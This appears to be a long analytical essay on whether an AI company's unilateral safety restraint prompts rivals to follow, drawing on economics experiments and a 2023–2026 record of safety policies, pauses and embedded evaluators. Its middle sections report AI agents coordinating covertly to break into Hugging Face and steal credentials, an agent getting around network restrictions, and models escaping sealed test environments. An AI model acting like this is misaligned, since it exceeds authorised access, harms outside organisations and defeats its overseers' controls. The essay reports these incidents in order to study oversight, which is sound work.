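A refusal in a group of eight changes the outcome only if the other seven also refuse. About 41 per cent refused, so the chance that seven others picked at random would all refuse was 0.414⁷, or about 0.2 per cent. One refusal therefore saved an expected 8 × 0.0021 mice, or roughly a sixtieth of a mouse, compared with a whole mouse for somebody deciding alone. The rise of 12.6 percentage points in killing looks small next to that fall in expected effect.

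One reason is that the participants were far too optimistic about one another. About half of them put the chance that everyone else had refused at 10 per cent or more. At 10 per cent, a refusal saves 0.8 of a mouse on average, so by their own estimates many participants had nearly as much reason to refuse as if they had been deciding alone. Participants who expected others to refuse were also more likely to refuse themselves. Of the 17 who thought that nobody else in their group had agreed, only one took the money.

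About 18 per cent of those who saw no chance that their choice would be decisive still refused. Falk and Szech suggest that they were following a rule against killing, regardless of the result, though some may have made a mistake. Their refusal fits the idea that a person can have a reason not to take part in a harm that will happen anyway, but it isn't evidence that the idea is correct.

Falk and Szech ran a second experiment with 481 people, who chose between keeping €10 and sending €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, if even one member kept the €10, the charity received none of the group's €120 donation. Some groups chose simultaneously, and in others members chose in turn, knowing what those before them had done.

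| Situation | Share who kept the money |
|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 39.7% |
| In a group, all choosing at once | 58.3% |
| In turn, choosing first | 43.3% |
| In turn, later, nobody before them having kept it | 26.3% |
| In turn, somebody before them having kept it | 94.8% |

People who saw an unbroken run of donations were more generous than people deciding alone. This may have been because they were more likely to be pivotal than those who chose first, or because they had just learned that the others in their group were decent. After a single selfish choice, almost everyone who followed also chose selfishly. Only two of the thirty groups that chose in turn saved their donation.

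Falk and Szech then surprised the participants with a second round. Selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups that chose simultaneously and by 14.2 points (a statistically borderline rise) in groups that chose in turn, but by less than one point among people deciding alone. The groups had learned how badly the first round went. If companies learn in the same way, a failed attempt at joint restraint could make the next attempt harder.

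### The excuse that somebody else would do it

In the mouse experiment, another person's choice might make a refusal futile, but a refusal did not prompt anyone else to step in. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) examined whether people use the replacement argument to justify acting selfishly. Participants who turned down a profitable but questionable action could expect another participant to take it and collect the profit.

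*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reported that people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else would have done so anyway, but only where no social norm classed the action as immoral. The 2023 version of the paper made a weaker claim, that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits this excuse. The weaker claim seems more reliable, because a later experiment found people ignoring a norm that they themselves accepted.

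Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, had people trade for profit, with each trade cancelling a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market each person could trade a single unit, and in a second, up to three. In both, a trader who held back could reduce the total number of trades. In a third market every trader could serve all the demand alone, so anyone who held back left the trade to somebody else. Some trades brought only minuscule gains, and so did the most harm for the money. In the third market 83 per cent of people attempted these trades, compared with 16 per cent in the first and 32 per cent in the second.

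The participants rated this trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but how far they lived up to their own standard varied between markets. When Ziegler and colleagues put together people whose earlier choices were all close to the median, and told them so, just as much harmful trading took place, so a few unscrupulous traders were not responsible. They also gave some traders information from earlier sessions that led them to expect more activity from others, and those traders became more active themselves. This is stronger evidence that expectations about others affect behavior than the link between beliefs and choices in the mouse experiment, where participants stated their beliefs just after choosing and may have assumed that others had done what they did.

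The norm may have held in one set of experiments and failed in the other partly because the settings differed. *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a conference paper on the same excuse, counts Bartling and Özdemir's work among the studies done outside a market. The traders competed with one another over repeated rounds. AI companies are closer to the traders in that respect. Many of them already say publicly that racing is dangerous, yet they seem to race anyway, much as the traders professed a norm and then broke it under competition.

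Just mentioning the excuse may have an effect. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025), a preliminary draft, reports a survey of 2,414 people representative of the German population. Participants chose between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions, for example an €85 flight from Munich to Paris or a €110 train ride. The choices were hypothetical, but for a random fifth of participants, one of them led to a real payment or a real donation to a climate charity. Some participants read that both options still had seats available and that other people faced the same decision. Others read the same information, plus a statement that someone else might take the flight if they didn't.

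The added sentence made people choose the high-emission option more often, especially for travel and clothing. It also made them think such choices were more common and acceptable. A different excuse, that the seat might stay empty and go to waste, had a larger effect. Both excuses made selfish choices more likely, even though they imply opposite things about what other people will do. This suggests that many people were not calculating their effect on emissions at all.

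In 2013, Falk and Szech reported that 45.9 per cent of people would kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone and 75.9 per cent would do so in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the difference but traced it to repetition, because people in the market had decided many times and people alone only once. This criticism applies less to the experiments with groups of eight, where the first-round choices already differed and a second round barely changed what people did alone. Ziegler and colleagues had people make individual decisions as often as market ones, and still found some loss of moral restraint in the single-unit market.

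### Matching what others give

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, studied a game in which every contribution helps the group. Students in groups of four each had 20 tokens. A token was worth 1 to a student who kept it, or 0.4 to each of the four if it went into the common pool. Contributing a token therefore left the giver 0.6 worse off and raised the group's total by 0.6, whatever anyone else did. Each student filled in a table with how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. The table determined the actual payment for one randomly chosen member of each group.

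Half of the 44 students in the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About a third gave nothing, however much the others gave. Herrmann and Thöni repeated the experiment in Russia in 2009 and found a similar share of conditional cooperators, but the other participants were split differently among the remaining types.

A conditional cooperator in this game can't be responding to the chance of being pivotal, since a token does the same good however much the others give. Fairness is a more natural explanation, because people will make a sacrifice for others only if those others make it too. So when a company says it will slow down only if its rivals do, it may be objecting to the unfairness of going first rather than to the futility, which is the reason companies usually give.

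Conditional cooperation tends to decay. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the usual decline in contributions over repeated rounds to people wanting to give somewhat less than others do. If everyone gives three quarters of the previous round's average, contributions fall from 12 tokens to 9, then to 6.75, then to about 5, without anyone becoming more selfish. Safety spending could fall in the same way if companies promised to match their rivals' average but each interpreted that average slightly in its own favour.

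### A target that the group can miss

The games most like a coordinated pause have a threshold. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everybody kept what they had left. If it didn't, they lost all of it with a probability they knew from the start.

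If every player gives an equal share of the target, €20, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each keeps an average of €4 when the risk of loss is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. Ten groups played at each level of risk. At 90 per cent, five reached the target and the other five narrowly missed it. One group reached it at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent.

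Failure at 10 per cent was not a bad outcome, since the players were better off keeping their money. Oddly, these groups still paid in about €73 on average, which was too little to achieve anything, when they would have done best to pay nothing. The narrow failures at 90 per cent were costlier. Any member who has money left and sees the need can rescue a group that is a few euros short in the last round, yet some groups fell short because each player left the final contribution to the others.

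Economists later ran the same game in Germany with 240 students and a 50 per cent risk of loss. The computer set each player's contributions for the first three rounds. In half of the groups, every player paid a total of €6 over those rounds. In the other half, three players paid €12 and had €28 left, while three paid nothing and still had €40. Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal groups did. In another twenty groups, players could twice announce how much they meant to give in total. The announcements were not binding, but seven of the ten equal groups and six of the ten unequal groups reached the target.

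The unequal groups found it hard to succeed because two rules that sound fair each leave one side with nothing to gain on average. Each group needed €84 more. If all six players gave the same €14 from then on, a poorer player would finish with €14, which is also what that player could expect from giving nothing and facing the even chance of losing €28. If everyone's total contribution came to €20 instead, a richer player would finish with €20, which is also what that player could expect from giving nothing. Both sides benefit from any split in which the richer players each give between €14 and €20. An announcement lets the richer players show early that they will accept such a split, and the groups that succeeded were generally those in which the richer players made up for the unequal start. With ten groups in each condition, though, a difference like that between five and seven successes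 could easily be luck.

In both versions the players knew exactly where the target was. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, a 2012 experiment, found that players still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the consequences of missing the target would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the target was.

Milinski's numbers can illustrate why. Suppose the risk of loss is 90 per cent, each of the six players has €20 left, and the target is equally likely to be anywhere between €80 and €160. Another €2 then raises the chance of success by 1/40, which is worth €0.45 (€18/40) to the player who pays it and €2.70 to the group. With a known target of €120 and €118 in the account, the same €2 would have been worth €18 to that player. Kagan's argument relied on this kind of ignorance to give everyone an impartial reason to contribute. That reason survives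 here, since the group gains more than the €2 contributed, but the player no longer has a selfish reason to contribute. The collapse suggests that the players had mostly been acting on the selfish reason. Nobody knows how many AI developers must slow down, or by how much, to avoid a catastrophe, so a pause may be closer to this version of the game than to Milinski's.

### One's own choice as evidence about other people

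Symmetry arguments depend on people treating their own decision as a sign of what others like them will decide. In 1984, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested whether people do this by asking Stanford students to imagine an election with four million supporters of each of two parties and four million unaligned voters. Some students read that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in larger numbers. Others read that both parties' supporters would turn out in equal numbers and the unaligned voters would decide the result. All the students imagined supporting the same party.

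One vote among millions has practically no effect in either case. But the students who read that supporters' turnout would decide the election were more likely to think that their party would win if they voted than if they stayed at home. They were also more willing to vote. They seem to have reasoned that if they voted, people like them would probably vote too. This reasoning fits evidential decision theory, though some students may instead have felt a stronger duty to do their part once their side's turnout mattered.

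In another experiment, Quattrone and Tversky had students hold an arm in painfully cold water before and after exercise. They told some that people with healthy hearts could bear the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the opposite. After exercise, most students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart, and most denied having tried to change it. Keeping an arm in the water could not have made their hearts healthier. The denial matters because a person who knowingly holds out to get a good result makes that result unreliable as evidence about their heart. A company that adopted a safeguard in order to have evidence that its rivals were adopting it would weaken that evidence in the same way.

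Eldar Shafir and Tversky came closer to the developers' problem in 1992, with students who played prisoner's dilemmas for money. Only 3 per cent cooperated when they knew that the other player had defected, 16 per cent when they knew that the other had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they didn't know. On causal reasoning, people who would defect in both known cases should also defect in the unknown one. But a student who doesn't know the other's choice can hope that cooperation on one side goes with cooperation on the other, and that hope disappears once the choice is known. Shafir and Tversky also thought that people often fail to think through each of several possibilities, which would produce the same pattern without any belief in a connection.

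Either way, the effect depended on participants not knowing what the other person had chosen. Developers can often see whether a rival has released a system or announced a pause, so symmetry reasoning is likely to influence them mainly when they decide in secret or at the same time. The findings also don't show that the reasoning is correct, since a causal decision theorist can accept all of them as evidence of a common mistake.

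### From volunteers to companies

Because the experimenters assigned people to conditions at random, they have good grounds for saying that the position itself changed what people did. It is less clear how much it would change what a company does, and not only because the sums were small. In the rule that Falk and Szech use to describe the mouse experiment, a person takes the money if its value exceeds the moral cost of the deaths multiplied by the chance of being pivotal. Raising the gain and the moral cost by the same factor leaves the choice unchanged. But Falk and Szech think it plausible that eight deaths weigh on people far less than eight times as much as one. If executives feel the same about much larger numbers, increasing the money and the number of deaths by the same factor would favour the selfish choice.

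Secrecy probably matters too. Participants in the mouse experiment collected their pay in sealed envelopes, so nobody knew what any of them had chosen. A company that abandons a safeguard may have to explain itself to customers, regulators and its own staff, which gives it a reason to behave better than the volunteers, but only where outsiders can see what it does. Another difference is that most of the volunteers were students with no duty to anybody else, while executives answer to investors and may feel obliged to make a profit for the firm.

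The biggest difference from AI companies is that the volunteers chose for themselves. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. Players could elect a representative to contribute for their country, and vote that person out after a game. They tended to elect selfish representatives, who held their contributions down until fairer players made up nearly all of the shortfall. If boards choose chief executives this way, a company could bargain harder than most of its people would for themselves. The tactic also depends on some players being fairer, and a group of companies that had all chosen their leaders this way might have no such players.

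The mouse experiment may apply most directly inside a company. Suppose a dangerous release would be stopped only if all eight managers objected. Each might expect somebody else to approve it and therefore say nothing, even if most of them would have stopped it if the decision had been theirs alone. Falk and Szech advise organisations to make individuals responsible for such decisions and to avoid procedures in which the least scrupulous member's support is enough for approval. Whatever its rivals were doing, a company could follow that advice by giving one named person the power to stop a release.

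## What AI developers have done when acting alone was costly

Unlike people in experiments, who usually choose in private, AI companies make many dated promises in public, so outsiders can see what a company's rivals do after it takes a costly precaution. There were few such cases between 2023 and 2026, and in most of them another event at about the same time could also have influenced the rivals.

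### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set out the security and safeguards that models at each level would need. If its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release until the safeguards were sufficient. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe.

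In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and added a clause about competitors. Anthropic said it might lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because the marginal risk from its own models would then be small. It said it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

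Version 3.0, from February 2026, went further. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reason was that less careful rivals would set the pace if it stopped alone. This condition has some logic, since a company that pauses alone can delay a dangerous system only by the length of its lead. But Anthropic judges the size of its own lead, and a company nervous about its rivals will tend to think its lead is small.

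Other companies followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs later, but by then they had also promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also included escape clauses like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. They may have copied Anthropic or responded to the same pressure. If they copied it, a developer that weakens a promise also has to consider that others may weaken theirs in response.

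In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same. In the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, Reece (2026) pointed out that a general pause would be convenient for a company whose billions in revenue would keep coming in. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary by a software engineer, dismisses the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", since one of the rivals will always refuse. Both complaints have some merit, because the offer commits the company to nothing until somebody accepts it. However, a company that sincerely wanted a joint pause would make the same offer. A better sign of sincerity is whether the company works to make acceptance possible. Anthropic told Scientific American that it would spend the following months convening governments, researchers and rival companies to find out whether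 a coordinated slowdown could work.

### A letter asking for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. A copy of the signatory list saved that day has 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total soon passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, two of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

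The Next Web reports that the signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wrote, in a sentence Reece quotes, that the world "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Axios reported that they explicitly acknowledged that no laboratory could bear the consequences of slowing down alone.

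One reason to request tools before a pause is that a company willing to stop only if its rivals stop needs a way to check that they have, and no such system exists yet. Another likely reason is that people who disagree about pausing can agree on wanting the option. Amodei signed the letter, and four months later he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He and many others would presumably not have signed a letter that demanded one.

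OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording. The letter was therefore not a revolt by staff. The companies gave up very little by endorsing it, since it committed neither of them to slow down.

### Two companies pause some of their work

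A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to a summary by the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They stole credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

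OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around its network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and, the Press Trust of India reported, paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters later relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

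Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own, in which its Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and got into outside organisations' systems (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

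These pauses came close together, but neither company seems to have copied the other. Each stopped the kind of work that had just gone wrong, whereas a company imitating a rival's restraint or trying to match its sacrifice would more likely have stopped the same work as the rival. The pauses were also partial. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

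Google, Meta and xAI made fewer concessions. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal to slow down. Google announced its new Gemini 4 Argon model at the end of that month, but restricted access at first. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that xAI's Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry had no need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. A company may thus hold something back for its own reasons while rejecting the case for joint restraint.

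The two companies that paused most had the most prominent incidents, but Alberto also describes them as the two that dominate the frontier. In the models of racing, a frontrunner has more reason to pause than a laggard, so their position could explain why they paused more than the other three just as easily as their incidents could. Five companies are too few to separate the two effects.

### Embedded evaluators

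The clearest case of one company following another began on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had started to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could do catastrophic damage within a year. He proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, giving outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The second step was coordination among companies in democracies, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

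A company that can show its rivals what it is doing makes it easier for them to slow down too, which was Amodei's reason for putting evaluators first. In models of two firms that watch each other, mutual restraint lasts only if each detects the other's cheating soon enough.

Altman replied the same day. He agreed about pacing, called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too. The timing and wording of that pledge are hard to explain except as a response to Anthropic's. But OpenAI might well have expanded its outside testing anyway, without promising this much access. Outside groups had already investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's cooperation, and Altman also said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

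Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator within a week. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. The choice was awkward because the two companies already ran a joint business group. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

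METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was a stronger choice in that respect. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

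OpenAI took longer. In October it dismissed three safety researchers for, it said, breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026) reports. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

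- Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, a narrower task than METR had proposed.
- Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests.
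- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

These are serious investigations by credible groups, but the assessors have far less access than an employee would. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors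 over time.

Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

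Mowshowitz's most important criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main job Amodei intended for embedded evaluators. Without that check, a rival willing to slow down only if OpenAI did would still have to take OpenAI's word that it had slowed down.

Anthropic has given outsiders more access, but not full access either. A METR study published in November, based on internal data and interviews with staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might limit further acceleration. The estimate reflects poorly on a company that says the industry should slow down, so outsiders did learn something important,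 but they couldn't learn some of what METR considered most relevant to the risk. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz concludes that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

OpenAI thus quickly said it would follow Anthropic but did so only in part. Students in the public-goods experiments similarly contributed a little less than they thought others were giving. Embedded evaluators are also fairly cheap. Anthropic's $1 billion over five years is about 1.2 per cent of the $81 billion it raised when it listed on the stock market in November. Even if OpenAI had matched every detail, that would be little evidence of whether a company will follow a rival that gives up part of its lead.

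### A delay that didn't wait for rivals

Anthropic gave up more that autumn when it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) described the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as one of several voluntary actions meant to show that Anthropic believed in the laws it was proposing. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

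Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

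As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait when acting alone is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as it would be under such a law.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is more than six weeks ahead, it delays the arrival of more dangerous systems by six weeks and keeps its lead. If it is level with OpenAI, it delays their arrival only if OpenAI also waits, though Anthropic's own next model may still be safer. The effect also looks small beside METR's estimate. At twice the old speed, a year with a complete six-week stop would still produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. Anthropic hasn't stopped completely,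 since smaller research projects continue.

Tech Trenches also questions whether outsiders can know that the delay happened. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when the work is good enough to resume. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something.

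Anthropic may have sacrificed more in an earlier case. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. This too is the company's own estimate.

The second essay also contains Amodei's fullest account of how one company changes others, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. An example could plausibly spread this way even if the rivals don't care about safety. However, he names no practice or company, and he has an interest in the claim because it supports Anthropic's decision to compete at the frontier. He concedes that the race to the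 top works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

### Copying and other explanations

Several pressures usually came before each step:

| Step | Rival's example | Own incidents | Government or investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | none that closely matches | Hugging Face attack, July | talks with White House officials about pacing, July |
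| OpenAI promises evaluators, 12 September | Anthropic's promise, the same day | the same attack | the same talks |
| OpenAI signs with four evaluators, November | METR's access to Anthropic, October | the same attack and a training incident in September | White House accord, September; California lawsuit |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | OpenAI's pauses, August and September | escapes from test environments, though Amodei says no incident was the reason | the accord; stock-market listing |

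The White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, came on 29 September, more than two weeks after Altman's promise, so it can't explain that promise. It could explain the four agreements OpenAI announced in November. OpenAI linked them to the accord and, as Mowshowitz observes, didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reads this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. But OpenAI said only that the work "also" supported its commitments under the accord, which is a much weaker claim. The accord was voluntary, but California sued OpenAI over its safety record at about the time of the announcement, so the company had reasons to look cooperative whatever Anthropic did.

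Incidents are an especially troublesome explanation because an accident at one company can frighten all of them. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. If Anthropic took his advice, its later caution was partly a response to OpenAI's failure. This kind of influence between rivals doesn't give a company a reason to set a good example.

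The stock-market explanation, that a reputation for caution might attract investors, applies mainly to Anthropic. The company had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus by the time of Amodei's first essay, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and it published the second eleven days after its shares began trading. The shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the second essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That rise is poor evidence of how investors saw the delay, because they could already have read about it in October and, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the shares that day. But it does suggest that investors didn't punish the company much for a six-week delay.

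OpenAI's September pledge shows that rivals sometimes respond to a company that goes first. It doesn't show how often, because people remember the examples that others followed. A fair count would include the measures that nobody copied, but no company has published a list of those. The delay announced on 30 November is too recent to count either way.

Whether going first is worthwhile depends heavily on how often rivals follow. In the five-developer game, suppose each rival has only a 0.1 chance of adopting the safeguard if nobody goes first. Adopting costs 1, both for a developer that publicly goes first and for each rival it persuades. Counting only the five companies' gains and costs, going first is worthwhile if it raises each rival's chance of adopting above about 0.36. The record is far too short to show whether real companies are above or below such a figure. Even a rival that followed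 only one example in ten would follow at least one of the first four about a third of the time.

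## The dispute over whether a company should stop alone

People who fear the same catastrophe can still disagree about whether a company should stop alone, because the record is too short to show how often rivals follow a company that goes first. They argued about it at length in autumn 2026, after Scott Alexander published "Against SURA" (short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Alexander uses the term for the view that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect rivals to race on, that safety-minded employees should resign whatever their job and however well their employer compares with others, and that safety-minded countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries don't.

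Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause. In his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause keeps explaining that under the pause China would stop training new systems too, while an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead. The supporter grants that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat, and would much rather discuss those possibilities.

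### The fallback plan

Plan C is what Alexander wants if there is no global pause. As Buterin summarises it, companies that care about alignment (making AI act on human values) race to widen their lead over companies that don't. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe, then release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

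Many conditions have to hold for this to work. The careful companies must be ahead when the danger arrives, and must recognise it. After years of racing, they must trust one another enough to pause when each would gain most from cheating. Their lead must be long enough to finish the safety work, and the system they release must presumably protect people from the less careful systems that follow.

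Alexander is fairly optimistic. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces in his reply, Alexander put the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and gave "a really good" version of the fallback a more than 90 per cent chance of working. He reasoned that the danger in such a favourable world would be a little under half his overall figure. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

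Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that success would mean a series of stopgaps holding until AI systems can do most of the alignment research themselves, but he is much less sure that this would happen. He thinks the companies might carry out the plan badly, or solve alignment and then do something disastrous with the result. He also rejects Alexander's suggestion that models inherit virtue by learning to imitate people.

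Alexander's main complaint is that a global pause needs public concern, well-informed politicians and technology for checking compliance, while the fallback needs companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment. A call to stop or resign works only on people who listen to it, so it may remove the most careful people from the race and leave the others in it. By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander thinks the call makes sense only for someone who believes some combination of these claims: alignment is close to hopeless under competition, racing is evil in itself, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help bring about a pause.

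Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, takes Alexander's side for economic reasons. Monitoring a system during training costs money, and so does delaying when something looks dangerous. A company can afford these precautions only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. But Decker also thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. If he is right, a company that loses a few months' lead now has plenty of time to regain it before it matters most. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

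Alexander also argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of the hope lies in the fallback. Mowshowitz agrees, given the uncertainty, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. Alexander concludes that people should work for a pause while preparing for its failure. Mowshowitz thinks this is right for the world as a whole, but not obviously for one person or company. It would ruin the fallback if everyone worried about alignment left the industry at once, but one more engineer who leaves and explains why would weaken it very little and might help the campaign for a pause. Mowshowitz expects reasonable calls to stop to help both plans, though he is less sure they would help the fallback.

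### A pause that can end

Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the proposal, and says Alexander admits this deep into the post. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If this doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

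The company also sets its own definition of the pause, so it can choose which of its existing teams and projects will stop. This disrupts its other work less than an industry-wide definition would. It offers to adapt and strengthen the definition later with other companies and countries, so that their definitions can gradually become compatible.

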